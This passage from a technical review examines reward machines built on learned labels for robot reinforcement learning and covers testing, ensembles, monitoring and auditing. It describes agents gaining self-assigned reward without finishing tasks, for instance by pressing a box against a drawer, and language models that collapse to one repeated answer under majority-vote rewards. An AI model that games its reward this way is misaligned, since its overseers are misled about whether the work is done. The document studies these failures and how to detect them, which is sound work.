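*RM-VLM* still needs true labels for some recordings, to estimate the error rates in its belief update. Rough estimates may be enough. On Logic with 2% noise, assuming half or twice the real error rate changed the success rate by at most two points, but with 5% noise, assuming twice the real rate reduced the success rate to zero.

The researchers also used true results to choose which version of each policy to keep. In OGBench-Scene, they tested the policy on 50 episodes after every 20,000 training steps and kept the best version, for a total of 2,500 scored episodes per run. They measured the final success rates on separate episodes, so the numbers in the table are fair, but a developer without true labels couldn't choose a policy this way.

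### What the queries cost

Labelling the propositions took about 30 GPU-hours for GeoGrid, 70 for OGBench-Scene and 125 for MiniWorld-Pickup. Adding GVL's progress estimates roughly doubled these totals. For comparison, one offline training run took 2.5 to 8.5 GPU-hours. A fifth task with the same propositions could reuse the labels and would need no new queries, whereas a method that scores whole tasks must process the recordings again for each task.

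The small classifier makes training by trial and error practical. At the GeoGrid labelling rate of about two answers per second, labelling five propositions at each of 10 million steps would take about 6,400 GPU-hours. With the classifier, a training run took about three GPU-hours.

Whole-task scoring requires few model queries when one grade per episode is enough. The real robot trained by Lee and colleagues took 6,000 steps per task in episodes of up to 70 steps, so each task needed as few as 86 grades. On a real robot, the time spent moving the arm and resetting the scene probably matters more than the queries.

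### Yes-or-no questions or a single score

For tasks with several steps in a set order, the evidence favours asking a separate question about each proposition. The reward machine provides memory, which a score for shuffled frames lacks. A developer can also measure the errors for each proposition and see which detector is causing problems, such as the window detector in OGBench-Scene.

But the whole-task methods in that comparison used a general model with 31 billion parameters, not an evaluator trained on robot videos. Nobody seems to have compared a reward machine with Robometer or RoboReward on the same tasks. A stronger model that watches a video in order might track the steps by itself, which would make the reward machine less useful. The tests by Liang and colleagues suggest that evaluators could not do this reliably in November 2026, at least for rewards during an episode. Stronger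 models should also answer the yes-or-no questions better, so progress in vision should help both approaches.

Some tasks, such as "fold the shirt neatly", have no obvious list of propositions, and a grade from 1 to 5 may be the best available reward for them. For a short task with one visible result, such as opening a drawer, a reward machine has little to keep track of, and a grade at the end has already worked well on a real robot. It is still worth checking separately whether the right drawer is open.

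## Checking that high self-assigned reward means the task is done

Some labels will be wrong, whether they come from a small classifier or a large pretrained model, and an agent that computes its own reward from them gets credit for the mistakes. The agent's return can't reveal this because it is computed from the same labels. Training makes the problem worse because it reinforces whatever behavior earns reward, and triggering a wrong label is often easier than doing the task.

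Suppose a robot's detector for "the red box is lifted" also fires when the gripper presses the box against the side of a drawer. At its current skill, the robot lifts the box in one attempt out of ten, which takes 300 steps. It manages to press the box against the drawer in one attempt out of two, which takes 50. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Li and colleagues used to train their robot, an attempt at each is worth

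$$0.1 \times 0.99^{300} \approx 0.005 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 0.30 .$$

Pressing is worth about 60 times as much, so the robot will practise pressing and may stop trying to lift the box. Its perceived return will rise throughout, so people can notice the problem only by comparing the robot's behaviour with something other than the learned labels.

### Three ways to earn reward without success

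The specification may omit part of the intended task. Pickup-Each-Box requires the robot to lift the red, blue and green boxes in order, but doesn't say where to put them. A robot that throws each box off the table after lifting it can therefore earn full self-assigned reward. Its actual return is also 1, because that return uses the true labels but the same reward machine. Comparing self-assigned and actual returns therefore can't reveal a mistake in the specification. GPT-4o's machines for the Logic task each had one wrong transition, and an agent trained on one of them could have scored perfectly by both measures while doing the wrong task. Checks before training catch some of these mistakes, and watching the finished agent catches others.

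The labels may be wrong in unfamiliar states. In Pickup-Each-Box, the robot reaches for the blue box after moving the red one, which no recording shows. If the detector for the blue box fires whenever the gripper closes near two boxes lying side by side, the machine advances even though the blue box never left the table. The robot can then finish with a perceived return of 1 and an actual return of 0.

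Finally, the shaping reward may pay for something other than completion. Li and colleagues left the discount out of their shaping formula, so the agent keeps the reward for approaching a goal even if it then stops. Imagine that the robot has its gripper around the last box and is 20 steps from lifting it, where the potential is $0.9975^{20} \approx 0.95$. Lifting the box earns 1, but the potential drops to zero when the task ends, so the net gain is only 0.05. If one attempt in ten knocks the box off the table for good, and the potential falls to zero there too, trying is worth

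$$0.9 \times 0.05 - 0.1 \times 0.95 = -0.05 ,$$

ignoring the discount over these few steps. Waiting is worth 0, so the robot does better to hold still. The exact formula would charge it about 0.0095 for every step of waiting, or 0.95 in total, which makes trying the better choice.

| Failure | Perceived return, without shaping | Actual return | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification omits something | High | High | Watch episodes and ask whether the result is what the writer wanted |
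| The labels are wrong | High | Low | Compare the agent's labels with a person's |
| Shaping rewards something else | Low | Low | Log the shaping reward separately |

### High reward and no lifted boxes

Li and colleagues plotted the perceived return, based on the model's predictions, and the return under the true labels throughout training. The clearest failure was the end-to-end reward model, the baseline that predicts each task's reward directly. In DrawerWorld, a policy trained on these predictions earned a high perceived return but almost nothing under the true labels. Anyone who saw only the perceived return would have thought training had gone well.

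For the agent with the reward machine, the self-assigned return and the true return rose together. Li and colleagues describe this agent's rewards in GeoGrid as nearly perfect. For DrawerWorld, they report only that optimizing the agent's own reward also improved its true performance, so the agent could still have overestimated its success.

Composition may help for three reasons. First, the reward machine for Pickup-Each-Box gives a reward of 1 once and then stops. A network that predicts a reward at every step has no such limit, so an error of 0.01 per step adds up to 5 over 500 steps, five times the reward for finishing the task, unless the network also predicts that the episode has ended. Second, the labelling function uses only the current state, which may look familiar even when the history is unlike any recording. Third, the agent can earn the reward without lifting any box only by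 exploiting errors in three detectors in the right order. The experiments did not test which of these reasons mattered, or whether any did.

None of this guarantees that the agent will do the task. One weak detector is enough to let it skip part of the task. A robot that lifts the red and blue boxes and then triggers a false "green box lifted" earns the same reward of 1 as a robot that lifts all three. In Hold-Red-Box, the total reward has no limit, because the machine gives reward at every step where the label is true. If the robot finds a position that keeps the detector firing, staying there earns as much as holding the box. With a longer run or a different dataset, an agent could also find errors that the agents in the experiments didn't.

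### Language models that reward themselves

Researchers have also trained language models on rewards the models generate themselves, without a specification. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 answers to each problem, treated the most common one as correct, and rewarded the responses that agreed with it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses only the model's confidence as its reward and performed as well in mathematics as training on correct answers.

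These gains often don't last. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model by majority vote on about 17,000 hard problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell as the model learned to give almost the same final answer to every problem, which makes every vote unanimous. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even in their most stable settings, though it stayed stable on 128 problems or fewer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that training with confidence rewards collapsed in every setting, while majority voting helped only models specialised in mathematics.

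Shafayat and colleagues had some success using easier problems, early stopping, and votes from a frozen copy of the original model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later proposed checking answers with an outside tool, and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) proposed using confidence more selectively. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors each problem, because the vote is reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still described the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

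A majority vote changes as the model trains, so the model can make an answer "correct" by repeating it. The agent in Li and colleagues can't do this because its reward machine and labelling function stay fixed during training. It can only exploit states that are labelled wrongly. The frozen copy also keeps a language model's reward fixed, and it stabilised training at similar accuracy. This suggests that a fixed signal helps prevent collapse, but it doesn't correct errors already in the signal.

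### Testing the finished policy

To find out whether the task is done, someone has to check new episodes from the trained policy:

1. Freeze the policy and record new episodes, with starting positions like those it will meet in use. Save the video, the learned labels and the machine state at every step.
2. Have a person label the propositions from the video without seeing the agent's labels. The person should also note whether each episode achieved what the writer wanted, whatever the propositions say.
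3. Run the reward machine on both sets of labels and compare the perceived and actual return of each episode.
4. Where the results differ, find the first step at which the two machine states differ, and look at the edge that fired and the video around it. Later differences may only be consequences of the first one.
5. Add these episodes to the grounding dataset with the correct labels. Retrain the labelling function and then the policy, and test again on new episodes.

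A test of 100 episodes of Pickup-Each-Box might give these results:

| | Person: completed | Person: not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: completed | 84 | 12 |
| Agent: not completed | 1 | 3 |

The perceived return averages 0.96 and the actual return 0.85. This difference of 0.11 understates how often the labels were wrong, which was in 13 episodes, because the one missed success cancels out one of the 12 false successes. With 12 errors in each direction, the averages would be identical. It is therefore better to compare the returns episode by episode.

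If ten of the twelve false successes go wrong at the edge for the green box, and the video shows the gripper pressing the box against a drawer, the developer knows which detector to fix and what data to collect. Twelve episodes are few compared with the 350 original recordings, so it would help to record the same mistake deliberately from other positions. The new data should also include real lifts beside a drawer, or the detector may learn to output "no" whenever a box is near a drawer.

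Some of the 84 agreed successes are also worth watching. If the boxes end up on the floor but the writer wanted them on the table, the specification needs another condition, and more labels won't help.

After retraining the labelling function, the developer also has to retrain the policy. The old policy learned to exploit the old labels, so it will probably keep pressing boxes against drawers even when this no longer earns a reward. The retrained policy may exploit a different error, so the developer has to repeat the test.

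Labelling 100 episodes takes about eight hours at five minutes per episode. Labelling only the propositions that appear in the specification is faster. In a simulator, a program can do the labelling.

### How many episodes are enough

Even a perfect test result leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

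$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

| Test episodes | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

The perfect score on Pickup-Each-Box comes from five policies tested for 20 episodes each, so the 3% limit on the failure rate applies only to their average. Someone who wants a working robot would install one of them, and its failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

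The test episodes also have to resemble real use. If the green box starts in a closed drawer one time in ten, a test of 20 episodes has a 12% chance of missing that case. Testing each important kind of starting position separately avoids this, but the limits above then apply to each group on its own. A policy that succeeds in all 80 episodes with easy starts and all 20 with hard ones could still fail on 14% of hard starts.

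Repeating the test until a policy passes makes a pass less convincing. A policy that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 episodes without failing. If a developer trains and tests five such policies, there is a 48% chance that at least one passes. The developer should use small tests to find mistakes, save a larger set of new episodes for a final test, and set the pass mark before running it.

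The labels in the test can be wrong too. If the person misjudges 2% of episodes, the test can't reliably confirm a failure rate below 1%. A second person can label some of the same episodes to help estimate how often labels are wrong.

### Remedies and their limits

Other remedies are meant to prevent errors or detect them earlier. The most obvious is an ensemble, in which several labelling networks vote on each proposition. If each of five networks raises a false alarm in 1% of steps and their errors are independent, at least three will be wrong at once in only about one step in 100,000. But networks trained on the same recordings tend to make the same mistakes. If all five raise a false alarm in the same 0.3% of states, the ensemble's false-alarm rate can't fall below 0.3%, and the agent may learn to seek out those states.

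The same limit applies to language models that vote on answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error. With too few samples, the winning answer may not be the one the model gives most often. The model's most common answer may also be wrong, and more samples don't fix that. For detectors, training the networks on different recordings or giving them different camera views would probably help more than adding copies of the same network.

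Requiring all five networks to agree also makes the ensemble miss more events. If each network independently finds 95% of true lifts, all five will agree on only about 77% of them. An ensemble may be most useful for choosing which episodes a person should label, since disagreement shows where at least one network is wrong. Li and colleagues used a single labelling network, so their experiments provide no evidence about how well any of this works.

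A **penalty for unfamiliar states** reduces the reward when the agent moves far from the recordings. But Pickup-Each-Box requires the robot to go beyond the recordings. If lifting the other two boxes takes 300 unfamiliar steps, a penalty of 0.005 for each adds up to 1.5 before discounting. That is more than the reward of 1 for finishing, so the robot would do better not to try. With a much smaller penalty, the robot might still gain by pursuing false rewards. The right size depends on how often the labels are wrong in unfamiliar states, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

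For language models, the usual version of this idea penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. He et al. varied the strength of this penalty and three other settings, and nearly all the runs still degraded eventually. In their experiments, a model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from its starting point as one trained on 32, and only the larger set led to collapse. Staying close to the original model may therefore help prevent collapse, although the experiment does not prove this. An untrained robot has no useful behaviour to stay close to, so the penalty would have to measure distance from the recordings.

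**Early stopping** has better evidence. Shafayat and colleagues held out true answers for 1% of their problems, or about 170, and stopped training when accuracy on those was highest. Accuracy on other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so the stopped model was close to its best on those too. For a robot, a developer would save the policy at regular intervals and have people label a few episodes from each version. *RM-VLM* chose its robot policies similarly but used 2,500 scored episodes per run, which would take a person more than 200 hours to score at five minutes each.

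Early stopping helps only if some version of the policy did the task properly. The robot that from the start finds pressing easier than lifting will have no good version to go back to. If every version gets only 20 test episodes, the one with the highest score may just have been lucky, so the chosen policy needs a separate test.

A sudden jump in the agent's self-assigned reward can be a useful sign that its behavior needs a closer look. In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, the collapse coincided with such a jump. A jump in a robot's perceived return can mean that it has learned to lift the box or that it has found a false reward. Watching a few episodes from before and after the jump should show which happened.

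**Monitoring during use** is necessary because lighting, objects and starting positions can change after the final test. The simplest method is to have a person check a random sample of episodes. If the robot wrongly reports success in 2% of episodes and a person checks 5% of all episodes, they will find the first error after about 1,000 episodes on average. That may be acceptable for sorting toys but is much too slow for handling dangerous chemicals.

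Automatic checks can run on every episode. They can detect some contradictions without an extra sensor, such as reports that a box is in two drawers at once or that three boxes were lifted within a second. A scale under the table can confirm that a box has left the table, and this check is much easier than lifting the box. But the reading can be misleading too, since a box pressed against a drawer may also take weight off the scale.

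Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that an easy check can remain useful even when a model trains against it. They had a small model solve an arithmetic puzzle and check its own solutions. Around step 200, the model began to exploit the checks and its rewards became less accurate, but their accuracy then recovered, and the model's true performance kept rising. They expect checks by an outside program, such as a compiler or a proof checker, to be safer still, because these don't get less reliable as the model changes. Developers who want an independent alarm still need to keep it out of the reward, so that training doesn't teach the robot to avoid setting it off.

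Random sampling is also a weak defence against deliberate attacks. Li and colleagues warn that someone could design inputs that change the labels, so that the agent wrongly registers a subgoal as completed or a forbidden state as avoided. An attacker might do this only once, when it matters most. A second sensor is harder to fool, as long as the attacker can't reach both sensors.

### What an auditor can learn from the specification

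Li and colleagues argue that a readable specification makes agents easier to audit. An auditor can read the reward machine, simulate it and prove things about it before anyone uses the agent. If something goes wrong later, the auditor can trace it to a particular condition instead of searching through a neural network that outputs only a reward. Li and colleagues did not test this argument with auditors.

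The argument is convincing for the machine itself. An auditor can verify in minutes that the machine for Pickup-Each-Box gives no reward until it has read "red box lifted", "blue box lifted" and "green box lifted" in that order. The log of a failed episode also shows which edge fired and which label triggered it. An auditor has no comparable way to inspect the end-to-end reward model.

However, the proof covers only symbols, so it remains valid even if the detector for "green box lifted" fires whenever the gripper touches the green box. The labelling network, not the reward machine, determines what counts as a lifted box. In DrawerWorld, that network has about 81,600 adjustable numbers, and an auditor would learn very little from reading them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a formal language is unambiguous only once the meanings of its propositions are settled.

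People can also interpret the propositions differently. An auditor may read "lifted" as "held securely above the table", while the person who labelled the data counted any box a millimetre off the surface as lifted. An audit should therefore include the written definition of each proposition, its precision and recall on the final policy's episodes, and video of the moments when each edge fired.
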